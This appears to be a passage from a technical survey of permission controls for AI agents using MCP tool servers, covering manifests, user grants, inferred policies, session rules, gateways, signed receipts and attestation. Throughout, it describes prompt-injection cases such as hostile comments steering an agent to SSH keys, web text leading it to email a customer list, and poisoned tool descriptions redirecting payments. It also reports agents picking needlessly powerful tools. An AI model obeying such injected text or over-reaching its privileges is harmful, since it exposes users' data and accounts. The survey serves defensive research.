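| What it restricts | A server | A group of operations | A single call |
| Resources covered | Files, network addresses, secrets in environment variables | Accounts such as Gmail and Slack | Whatever the arguments name, such as a recipient |
| Default | Block | Block | Block |
| How long a grant lasts | Until the server stops, if the folder or address varies | One operation, one session or permanently | One task, with changes along the way |
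| What enforces it | A container around the server | A checker that holds the user's credentials | A checker between the agent and its tools |

Blocking by default is less common outside research. An audit in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that common agent frameworks let a developer choose which tools the model has, but don't check individual calls unless the developer adds a check.

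The duration of a grant matters as much as its breadth. If a user lets an agent read a calendar to arrange one meeting and never withdraws the permission, every later read is authorised even though the need for it has ended. *CreepScope* (2026) therefore distinguishes correct authorisation at each call from least privilege over a grant's lifetime. MCP recommends that servers start with minimal access to online accounts and request more when needed, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). Starting with minimal access does not by itself remove permissions once the need for them ends.

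### Manifests written by the developer

A server's developer knows what permissions the code needs and has to list them only once for all users. AgentBound takes this approach from Android, where developers list an app's permissions in a manifest file. An AgentBound manifest briefly describes the server and lists general capabilities, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. When the server runs, the user limits these to particular folders and web addresses, and its container blocks everything else.

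A false manifest is less useful to an attacker than a false annotation, because a server can write despite a read-only label but not if its manifest omits write permission. A dishonest developer must instead request more permissions than the server needs. This is the main weakness of manifests, because legitimate servers also need broad permissions. Bühler and colleagues generated manifests for 296 popular servers, of which 83.1% needed outgoing network access and 74.1% needed to read files. A malicious server that requests both looks ordinary, so the protection depends on which folders and addresses the user fills in.

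The researchers had language models write these manifests from the servers' code and documentation, then sent 96 to the developers for review. By the percentages they report, 17 developers accepted the manifest, four rejected it, four were still discussing it and 71 didn't reply. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is rough because it is based on only the 21 settled cases, 17 of which were acceptances.

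Two of the researchers also wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 96.5% of individual capabilities but matched completely for only 28 servers. In 23 of the 29 differences, the generated manifest left out a capability. Each omission could break part of a benign server, because AgentBound blocks whatever the manifest doesn't list.

The researchers then ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound blocked the attacks from eight, including two that secretly replaced a legitimate web address with another. It couldn't stop five, and it blocked only some of the attacks from the last server, which combined several. One of the five had a poisoned description that led the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with another tool. The transfers still went through a permitted service, so the container didn't block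 them.

In these tests, the researchers wrote or checked the manifests themselves, and one tester gave consent. The results therefore show what well-chosen permissions can block, but not whether ordinary users would choose well. The evaluation found small delays but did not measure how many ordinary tasks the restrictions broke.

### Grants made by the user

MiniScope leaves the decision to the user, who knows what the task is for, but works out what to ask:

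1. The agent submits a plan with the operations it wants to carry out.
2. MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan.
3. The user allows each new permission once, for the session or always, or refuses it.
4. MiniScope checks every call and forwards it with the user's real credentials only if a granted permission covers it.

The permissions are scopes from OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. Overlapping scopes complicate step 2. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one scope. MiniScope gives each scope *v* a cost, equal to the number of operations it unlocks, and sets *x*ᵥ to 1 if it selects the scope and 0 if not. It then minimises Σ cost(*v*)·*x*ᵥ while ensuring that each operation in the plan has at least one selected scope that covers it.

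Suppose a plan needs two operations. The narrowest scope for each unlocks five operations, while a third scope covers both and unlocks eight. MiniScope selects the third scope because the two narrow scopes together count as 5 + 5 = 10 unlocked operations.

This formula treats deleting an email as no worse than reading a label, although developers can substitute another. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* also points out that MiniScope's developers don't discuss whether the best solution is unique. Two sets of permissions may both be enough for a task while neither contains the other. In that case, "least privilege" doesn't determine a single set until someone decides which operations are worse.

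Even with this simple measure, Zhu and colleagues found excess permissions in six of the nine connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that they compared. In late 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations when its tools needed 32. The connector could modify and delete emails, although the interface advertised only reading.

The main weakness of having users grant permissions is that finer permissions mean more prompts. In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, MiniScope prompted for confirmation in 18% to 60% of cases, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. With a separate permission for each operation, a simulated security-conscious user had to answer four times as many prompts. The simulation measured how the fineness of permissions affects the number of prompts, but not whether real people would read them.

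MiniScope's coarser groups also have a drawback. Permission to send email covers any recipient, so a model can follow hostile instructions without exceeding its permissions. The researchers also assume that tools behave as specified, which excludes undeclared effects, and they did not test the system against attacks.

Software could learn users' preferences and answer some permission requests for them. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that predicted people's choices with 66.9% accuracy when it had no history for them, and 94.4% when it was confident. But the paper's user study found that people grant agents too much access, and a model that predicts their choices well will do the same.

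For now, such ideas are mostly found in research. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed systems for user-level permissions with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

### Policies set by an organisation

A company knows which of its data is confidential, and it can set limits that neither an employee nor an agent can loosen. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a design in which a proxy outside the agent enforces the data owner's policy. A separate policy for each agent can only narrow these limits. The proxy refuses access if it can't identify the agent or load the policy.

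AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends giving each agent only the tools its role requires, and warns against relying on the agent's own judgment. The evidence supports this warning. In tests with ten real MCP servers, Zhang and colleagues gave four leading models real privileges and exposed them to carefully written hostile instructions, which succeeded 84.8% of the time on average. Newer models may resist such instructions better, but agents also tend to choose more powerful tools than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 models did this in more than 30% of cases.

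The organisation has to write its rules before it knows the task. If an employee's role sometimes involves emailing customers, the rules let the agent email customers even when the employee has asked only for a summary. Writing the rules also takes skill. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), for example, uses logical rules written by hand for one deployment, and leaves it to future work to let ordinary users write their own.

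Companies that already restrict tools may do so fairly coarsely. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a production system that lists the permitted tools for each server but, at the time, did not yet have separate clearance for individual tools.

### Limits inferred by software

Software can infer limits from a server's code so that people don't have to write them. AgentBound's generator does this, as does mcp-sec-audit, a scanner by Huang and colleagues that recommends container settings based on signs of risky capabilities. But a tool's code may do things the tool shouldn't. If a generator simply listed every address in a malicious server's code, it would treat the attacker's address the same as the legitimate ones.

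Progent infers limits from the user's task instead. In its developers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. A language model writes a policy that allows only a search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack. The model proposes adding tools that read emails and post to Slack.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the permission to messages for that name.
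4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

The changes in steps 2 and 3 differ in risk. A new policy is a narrowing if it allows only calls that the old policy already allowed. Progent applies narrowings automatically and treats every other change as an expansion that needs approval. A solver for logical formulas compares the policies, so an expansion can't pass as a narrowing even if hostile text misleads the language model.

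Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB, in which agents do ordinary tasks while hostile instructions arrive in tool results. The agent and the policy writer both used GPT-4o.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defence | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo, first policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, all expansions approved automatically | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, a person reviews the policy and every expansion | 0% |
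| ASB, no defence | 70.3% |
| ASB, all expansions approved automatically | 3.9% |

With automatic approval, the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, so Progent seems to have broken few of them. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a person would have had to approve few updates.

The 1.0% result is often stronger evidence about the model than about the logical guarantee. When Progent approves every expansion automatically, the solver's comparison blocks nothing, and the low rate depends on the language model writing good policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may cause such policy updates to loosen the limits. The solver prevents this only if someone reviews the expansions or Progent refuses them all.

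Two later systems keep untrusted text away from the policy. In *Trident* (2026), the model that writes the policy receives the user's request, a basic policy and the tool definitions, but never the tool results or the planning model's proposals. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which sets the maximum permissions for the whole task before a coding agent reads any text from the repository. Keeping the text out is safer but less flexible. Under Trident, for example, Alice's email could not add permissions by itself, so the user would have to request a policy change.

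Progent and Trident both show the policy writer the tool definitions. This is reasonable if, as Progent's developers assume, attackers control only data such as emails. But whoever builds a malicious server also writes its tool definitions, and a poisoned definition could mislead the policy writer as well as the agent, so someone still has to check the definitions before the policy writer uses them.

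### One policy and four events

Suppose a server offers two tools for a code repository. `repo_diff` shows recent changes and `repo_commit` records new ones. A per-tool policy for the project folder `/work/shop` could look like this:

```
repo_diff     read: /work/shop    write: nothing       network: none
repo_commit   read: /work/shop    write: /work/shop    network: none
everything else: block, except reading the server's own program files
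```

The user asks what changed this week, and the following happens:

1. **A permitted call.** The model calls `repo_diff` on `/work/shop`. The tool reads the folder and returns the changes.
2. **An out-of-scope read.** A hostile comment in one of the files leads the model to call `repo_diff` on the folder with the user's SSH keys. This folder is outside `/work/shop`, so the sandbox refuses.
3. **A covert write.** Hidden code in `repo_diff` tries to save a script in the project folder, in a place where Git will run it at the next commit. `repo_diff` may write nothing, so the sandbox refuses again.
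4. **A covert call.** Another hostile comment leads the model to call `repo_commit`, which the user didn't request.

A per-server policy would have allowed the covert write, because it gives the server every permission that any of its tools needs. `repo_commit` needs to write to `/work/shop`, so `repo_diff` could write there too.

The per-tool policy allows the covert call, because `repo_commit` is writing where it's allowed to. A rule on calls, such as Progent's, could block that call by allowing only `repo_diff` for this request. But that rule wouldn't stop the covert write, which happens inside a permitted call.

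| Event | File limits per server | File limits per tool | Only `repo_diff` calls on `/work/shop` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted call | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Out-of-scope read | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Covert write | **Allowed** | Blocked | **Allowed** |
| Covert call | **Allowed** | **Allowed** | Blocked |

A host that wants to block all three attacks therefore needs fine-grained limits on both the calls and the process. In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) argue that the host is well placed to enforce limits because it knows the available tools, the intended action and the state of the session. They found that existing defences concentrate on tools and leave gaps at the host.

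Limits per tool are also harder to enforce than they look in the policy. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) explains that a host usually starts a local server once and keeps it running for the whole session. Both tools therefore share a process, and the operating system can't determine which of them is trying to write. The host would have to run each tool in its own process or change the shared process's limits before each call. The second option works only if the server handles one call at a time.

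Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, propose instead to define permission as a set of effects allowed for one task: what the agent may read, what it may disclose and to whom, what it may change and how much it may spend. Such a permission would rule out both the covert write and the covert call. But their proof that enforcement works assumes that each tool comes with a true description of its effects, which a malicious server wouldn't provide. They haven't yet measured the model in a deployed system.

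### Rules that depend on the session

Harm can also come from a sequence of calls that are each acceptable. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. According to Model Context Protocol, users routinely combine tools from several servers, so this risk arises from the session as a whole, not from any single server.

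A host can keep track of whether the agent has read private data and whether it has read untrusted content. Once both are true, it blocks outward communication or asks the user:

| Step | Private data read? | Untrusted content read? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads a customer list | Yes | No | Allowed |
| It emails a delivery date to a supplier | Yes | No | Allowed |
| It opens an unfamiliar web page | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
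| Text on the page leads it to email the list to a stranger | Yes | Yes | Blocked |

A rule for each tool would miss the theft. The database tool may read customers, the browser may open web pages and the email tool may send emails, so the last step looks no different from the second. A rule limiting recipients could help, but only if someone knew in advance whom the agent would need to email.

A stricter version removes the dangerous combination of permissions before the task starts. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), an agent that can read the company's database can't also send external email. This needs no tracking, but it would also have blocked the harmless email to the supplier.

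In *MCP Colors*, Willison (2025) describes a simpler scheme by Tim Kellogg with two labels. A tool is red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can do something critical, and the agent avoids mixing red and blue tools. The scheme also covers attacks that steal nothing, such as deleting a database. Kellogg used a language model to label about 200 tools.

These rules can be too restrictive for everyday work. An inbox is private and contains text from strangers, so reading a single email meets both conditions, and the agent can no longer reply to anyone. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) relaxes the restriction by considering who will receive a message. After the agent has read private data, its system blocks messages to blacklisted recipients and has a separate checker examine messages to unknown recipients. The agent can do more, but its safety again depends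 partly on a checker's judgment.

A session rule also requires labels for tools that read private data, and none of MCP's standard annotations provides one. Even with accurate labels, the rule would not have exposed `postmark-mcp`, because that server added blind copies to emails the user wanted to send.

Labels on tool results can also miss private data that a local server keeps between calls. According to *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, some systems base each label mainly on the tool and the inputs of that call. But the same server process receives the inputs of every call in the session, so it could save private text from one call and return it in a later, unrelated result that the system labels harmless. Starting a new process for each call would prevent this, provided the server can't store the text elsewhere.

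### A file-scope field and the end of Roots

MCP has no standard way for a server to request different file permissions for different tools. Huang and colleagues, who built MCP-FSD, suggest adding a field called `fs_scope` to each tool's entry in the server's tool list, stating which files the tool needs to read and write. The host could show this to the user for approval and then enforce what the user approved. For `repo_diff`, the field would list read access to the project and no write access.

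Enforcement distinguishes the `fs_scope` field from another annotation. If hosts only displayed the field, it would be a hint. The Model Context Protocol separates hints, which inform decisions, from contracts, which have to be true, and places contracts in the authorisation layer or the runtime.

The proposal leaves several problems open. The developer can't know where a user keeps a project, so the field would need a placeholder that the host replaces with the real folder. Tools that share a process would still be hard to restrict separately. And the field covers only files, so a tool could stay within its scope and upload everything it was allowed to read.

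Roots, an older MCP feature, let the host send a server a list of the folders the user wanted it to work in. MCP left enforcement to the server or host, so a malicious server could ignore the list. The July 2026 version of MCP deprecates Roots, Sampling and Logging.

This removes little protection, since Roots never stopped a server from opening other files. Non-malicious servers do lose a standard way to receive the user's folder limits, though, and `fs_scope` wouldn't replace it. A user can still name the folder in a server's launch settings, but the server may fail to check it, as Anthropic's Git server did with `git_init`. If the host also uses that setting to configure a sandbox, this mistake does much less harm.

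### How far the comparison with phones goes

Supporters of manifests and user grants often point to mobile apps, which routinely use both. The comparison is strongest as an argument about enforcement. On Android, the operating system checks permissions whenever an app tries to use a protected resource such as the camera. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) points out that MCP servers have no such central system. Some servers check nothing, many authorise access once and save the result, and only a few check again when a different agent makes the request.

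Android's list of permissions transfers less well. When Bühler and colleagues had their generator use it, some servers appeared to need access to text messages or the camera. These servers controlled a phone connected to the computer, so they actually needed permission to run commands.

A more basic difference is that a phone app usually has a fairly fixed purpose, while the permissions an agent needs change with each task. A photo app that requests access to text messages looks suspicious at installation, but an agent that requests access to email may be doing what the user asked or following an instruction on a web page. Phones have a version of this problem too. Wei and Xiong note that researchers showed in 2011 how one Android app could misuse another's permissions.

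### What would settle the right grain

The tests of the three systems can't be compared, because each measured something different:

| System | Attacks | Ordinary tasks broken | Effort for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBound | 14 malicious or vulnerable servers | Not measured | Not measured |
| MiniScope | Not measured | Not measured | Simulated users |
| Progent | Hostile text in the results of honest tools | Few | 6% of policy updates need approval |

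*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed evaluation criteria, and recommends measuring wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. A useful experiment would compare per-server, per-tool and per-call limits on the same servers, tasks and attacks. The attacks should include hidden code and hostile text, since the repository example suggests that limits at different levels stop different attacks.

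The experiment would also need real users, and researchers could adapt the design used in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants in that study supervise an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day. One group approves each action, another lets the assistant decide when to ask, and a third sets standing rules first. If each group instead set rules at a different level of detail, the results would show whether people make worse decisions when the choices become finer.

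Separating tools would be worth the extra work if per-tool limits blocked many more attacks than per-server limits without breaking more tasks. If users responded to finer choices by approving everything, software or an organisation would have to set the finest rules. Researchers should also keep cases where it is unclear which of two tools is more powerful, because whoever writes the policy then has to decide what "least privilege" means. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, these cases are discarded by ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of whether agents choose needlessly powerful tools.

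## The dispute over remote servers and permitted channels

The limits in the previous section assume that the user's side runs the tool's process and can close every channel the tool doesn't need. A remote server runs on its operator's machine, so the user can't sandbox it or trace its system events. Closing unneeded channels also doesn't stop a tool from misusing one it needs, as `postmark-mcp` did when it sent blind copies through the email service.

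Some people conclude that users should use only servers they can run and inspect themselves. Others would accept remote servers under a contract, with audits and limited credentials.

### What the user can still observe and control

One email tool might be a remote server that reads and sends email from the user's account. Another might be a local server that sends email through an outside service and secretly adds a recipient.

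| | Remote server | Local server that adds a recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent | The host can limit and record the arguments of each call, but not what the operator does with them | The host can do the same, and a proxy that decrypts traffic can record the request to the email service |
| Credentials granted | The user can choose what access to grant and can withdraw it, but until then the operator can use it even between calls | The user can issue a key that only sends email, but it usually works for any recipient |
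| Results returned | The host can check them before the model reads them, but they may be false | The success message can leave out the extra recipient |
| Records at the service | The email account's log should contain emails the operator sent, but not copies it kept | The email service's log should contain every recipient |

According to *MCPShield* (2026), tracing what a server does during a call is usually feasible only for self-hosted servers.

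A remote server can sometimes still reach the user's computer, though. *MCP-38* describes a flaw in `mcp-remote`, a client package for connecting to remote servers, that let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer by supplying a specially written web address during login. A sandbox around the client could contain this kind of attack, but not misuse of data on the operator's machine.

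### Leaks to an approved destination

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* tests whether a tool can misuse a permitted channel. The tool sends scanned documents to an outside text-recognition service, which the policy allows to receive invoices but not salary data. The tool keeps a salary sheet from an earlier call in memory and adds it to the next invoice it sends.

The researchers ran the tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a sandbox for MCP tools that Meta released in May 2026. Its stronger configurations blocked every direct connection to an unlisted address, but the salary data still reached the text-recognition service in all three trials of each of the seven configurations.

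The researchers also had a language model generate malicious versions of a note-reading tool, 91 of which worked. A list of permitted addresses stopped all 71 that sent data to the attacker's own address but none of the 20 that used an approved one. These numbers don't measure how common either attack is in practice.

The researchers propose a remedy called germline execution:

1. The host starts the tool in a clean process that never receives user data.
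2. For each call, it makes a disposable copy of that process for each group of destinations with the same permissions.
3. Each copy receives only the data its destinations may see.
4. A separate program, the broker, sends the copy's requests. The host discards the copy after the call.

The hidden code still runs, but the copy that contacts the text-recognition service doesn't have the salary sheet, so it can't send it. The researchers detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, compared with 51 leaks when they used a sandbox and labelled the results of each call. A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 ms. Four unmodified official servers worked normally over 780 calls, although median call times rose from 1.2–18.4 ms to 39.0–110.3 ms.

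This is good evidence that a host can stop data from one call leaking into another, provided someone labels the data and destinations correctly. The method wouldn't solve the blind-copy problem, because the email service has to receive the email anyway, and the broker would forward a request containing the same email and one more address. The researchers acknowledge that their method restricts what data a request contains but doesn't check whether anyone wants the request sent.

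The host can't make copies of a remote server, so it assumes that every reply may contain the most sensitive data the server was allowed to receive, and restricts where the reply can go. In one test, this stopped a remote tool from leaking data through its replies. It also blocked three public posts by an honest remote tool, whereas ordinary labels blocked one. The restriction could not stop the server's operator from keeping the data in either case.

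### Narrow and short-lived credentials

The most direct way to control remote servers is to grant less access. If an assistant has permission to read one calendar for an hour, its operator can't delete events, read email or use that access next week, but can still copy the whole calendar within the hour.

Praetorian's *MCP Server Security* warns that remote servers can enable unauthorised actions on connected platforms and collect credentials through OAuth logins. It also describes host settings that let the user always allow, review or block each tool on a Slack server. These settings cover only calls that pass through the host. A server operator that holds an access token, the credential OAuth issues, can use it without going through the host, and is then restricted only by the token's own limits.

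The July 2026 version of MCP ties a client's credentials to the authorisation server that issued them. According to Model Context Protocol, clients must also check the issuer's identity, when it is supplied, before completing a login. These rules make it harder to trick a client into sending credentials to the wrong party, but they don't narrow what a correctly issued token permits.

Narrow credentials do little to stop a tool from adding a hidden recipient, because the tool needs permission to send email. Short-lived tokens don't help either if the host renews them automatically. An email service could solve this by issuing a token for one message to named recipients and rejecting the message if the tool adds an address.

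### Gateways that inspect requests

An organisation can route its agents' calls to tool servers through a program called an MCP gateway. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, requests to remote servers carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can allow or refuse a call without reading the rest of the request. A gateway that checks only the header can block an email tool, but it can't detect a wrong recipient, because the recipient is in the call's arguments.

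The gateway has to read the whole call to check recipients. The email tool in *AgentPrivArena* (2026), a privacy test for agents, makes recipients easier to check because it has separate fields for the recipient and the text. *MCP-38* notes that network-level systems for preventing data leaks often don't inspect MCP messages.

Where the check happens also matters. A gateway between the host and the tool server receives the call, which names only the correct recipient. A proxy between the tool server and the email service receives the outgoing request, which also contains the blind-copy address, but the proxy can read it only if it can decrypt the request. Comparing the call with the request would expose the extra address. With a remote server, the request leaves from the operator's machine, so the user's organisation cannot make this comparison.

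*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) measured the median time for a policy decision at several positions:

| Position of the check | Median time |
|---|---|
| Software library in the agent | 39.5 ms |
| Outbound proxy | 54.7 ms |
| MCP gateway | 91.8 ms |

Running the gateway and proxy checks one after the other would therefore take roughly 150 ms, a small delay for an agent whose task takes many seconds. These figures measure only speed, not how many hidden effects the checks catch.

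A gateway can also affect how often covert calls succeed. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven gateways, four that gave the model every tool description at once and three that let it search for the tools it needed. In one setup, attacks through tools succeeded in 41% to 52% of cases with the full list and about 16% with search. The two designs did about equally well against hostile text in the data the agent read, because a gateway controls which tools the model receives but not the contents of web pages or documents.

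Agents using GPT-5.4 completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks with search and 87.2% with the full list. With the weaker GPT-5.1 in the same software, they completed 47.5% with search and 75.3% with the full list. Search is therefore a reasonable choice with a capable model, but the benchmark didn't test undeclared effects in a server's own code.

### Receipts signed by the receiving service

The email service has to process every recipient, so it can provide evidence that a dishonest tool would omit. A signed record from the user's side is weaker evidence. *CATP* (2026), which describes a system for such records, acknowledges that the system's receipts can't independently prove that the host is honest.

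Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello in which the receiving service signs the receipt:

1. The agent presents an authorisation token that contains its owner's public encryption key.
2. The service carries out the request and writes a receipt with the time, the outcome and fingerprints of the input and output.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and submits it to a public log.
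4. The owner retrieves the receipt, verifies the signature and decrypts it.

On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 ms and verifying one took 0.28 ms. These times exclude the network delay of sending receipts to a public log, although a service could do this in the background. A receipt is about half a kilobyte. The main obstacle is adoption, because services have no inherent reason to issue receipts. Figuera puts adoption at zero in 2026.

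Sello also lets an MCP server sign receipts for the calls it receives, but these are no more reliable than the server's own log. A receipt would expose the blind copy only if the email service signed it.

Even then, the standard receipt contains only a fingerprint of the request. To check it, the owner would have to know exactly what request an honest tool would have sent, and a mismatch wouldn't show what had changed. Sello lets services add their own fields, so an email service could list the recipients, and the owner could then find the unfamiliar address.

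Receipts from an email service could also reveal messages that a remote operator sent with the user's token. They wouldn't reveal a copy that the operator kept on its own machine, because keeping it involves no other service. Receipts can also miss activity if a service colludes with the operator or a public log returns only some of the genuine receipts. Until services issue receipts, their ordinary activity logs are the nearest substitute.

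### Attested execution

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area in which a program can run. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that such an environment supports remote attestation, which lets someone verify which program is running on a machine they can't inspect.

Attestation would let a reviewer who had read a remote server's source code confirm that the operator was running that code. But *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that MCP has no built-in support for attestation and no standard way to verify that a tool server runs in a protected environment.

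*ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that combines attestation with narrow credentials. For each sensitive call, the prototype issues a short-lived permission, called a lease, that specifies the expected program, the tool and limits on the arguments. A gate on the provider's side checks the lease immediately before the tool's code runs.

The evaluation covered six kinds of misuse and four kinds of ordinary task. OAuth alone blocked none of the misuse, while the full system blocked all of it and still allowed every ordinary task. The 95th-percentile time for normal calls rose from 12.20 to 15.34 ms, or 25.7%. Two other configurations were slightly faster than OAuth alone despite having more checks, so a difference of a few milliseconds may partly be noise.

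More seriously, these tests only simulated attestation. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.18 seconds for real attestation of a protected virtual machine and its graphics processor. A tool server may not need a graphics processor, so its attestation could be faster, but it would probably still add far more than 3 ms to any call that needed a new check.

Reusing an earlier check saves time, but an attacker can replace the program after it was checked. In tests by Ding and colleagues, accepting only checks less than 50 ms old blocked every such replacement. A limit of 500 ms blocked 60%, and a limit of five seconds blocked none.

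Ding and colleagues also assume that nobody can bypass the gate, although the provider or its platform controls it. The design is therefore most useful when an intruder has replaced an honest operator's software.

Attestation identifies the code a server is running but doesn't show whether that code has hidden side effects. An operator could run the malicious version of `postmark-mcp` in a protected environment and obtain a valid attestation for it. To recognize the problem, the user would have to know that a reviewer had rejected that version.

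Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sharing is caring* that attestation is also limited because it covers the code present at launch but not the channels through which data leaves. Their system, MICA, lets customers restrict these channels and verify the restrictions remotely. It added 2% to 4% to startup time. Setting a policy took about 1.5 seconds, and attesting a group of two or three protected environments took 246 to 598 ms. The prototype works only with Arm's protected-computing technology.

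With MICA, the operator of a weather server could prove that the server had no connection to an analytics company, even if nobody had reviewed all of the server's code. An email server would still need a connection to the email service. MICA can route that connection through an attested proxy, which could check the recipients, but someone would have to write the rule for that check and verify the proxy's code.

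### Run the server or trust an operator?

The case for using only servers that users can run and inspect themselves is that this gives them the most control. They can pin the version, restrict the process and record what it does. With an ordinary remote server, they have to trust the operator on all of this.

But `postmark-mcp` ran on users' own machines, and its source was available. Being able to inspect a server protects users only if they, or someone they rely on, inspect it.

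The opposing view is more practical for services that are already remote. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* describes Enclawed, whose developers wanted their agent to use Google's own servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. The host verifies a signed statement of each server's identity and clearance, allows only a fixed list of tools, and records each decision before the call. Despite the word "attested" in the title, this is not hardware attestation and doesn't show what code Google runs.

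Accepting such a server from Google can be reasonable, because Google already stores the user's email. An unknown company's server gives another party access to the same mailbox. Whether a server adds a new party matters more to the decision than whether it is remote. A contract with the new party may deter misuse and let the customer claim damages, but the customer has to prove a breach, and the operator holds most of the evidence.

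Researchers could test how often operators misuse data by connecting test accounts to many remote servers and planting a different fake email address for each server. A message to one of these addresses would point to the server that had leaked it. Frequent leaks by operators that had accepted contracts and audits would strengthen the case for running one's own servers. If no messages arrived, that would be weaker evidence that operators handle data properly, since an operator could keep the data without using it.

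A separate experiment could add hidden recipients to test emails at companies that use different safeguards, and measure how many each company finds and how quickly. If companies with remote servers and good records from their email service found as many as companies that ran their own servers, local control would offer little extra protection against this attack. If the companies with remote servers found far fewer, that would be a strong reason for companies to run their own.
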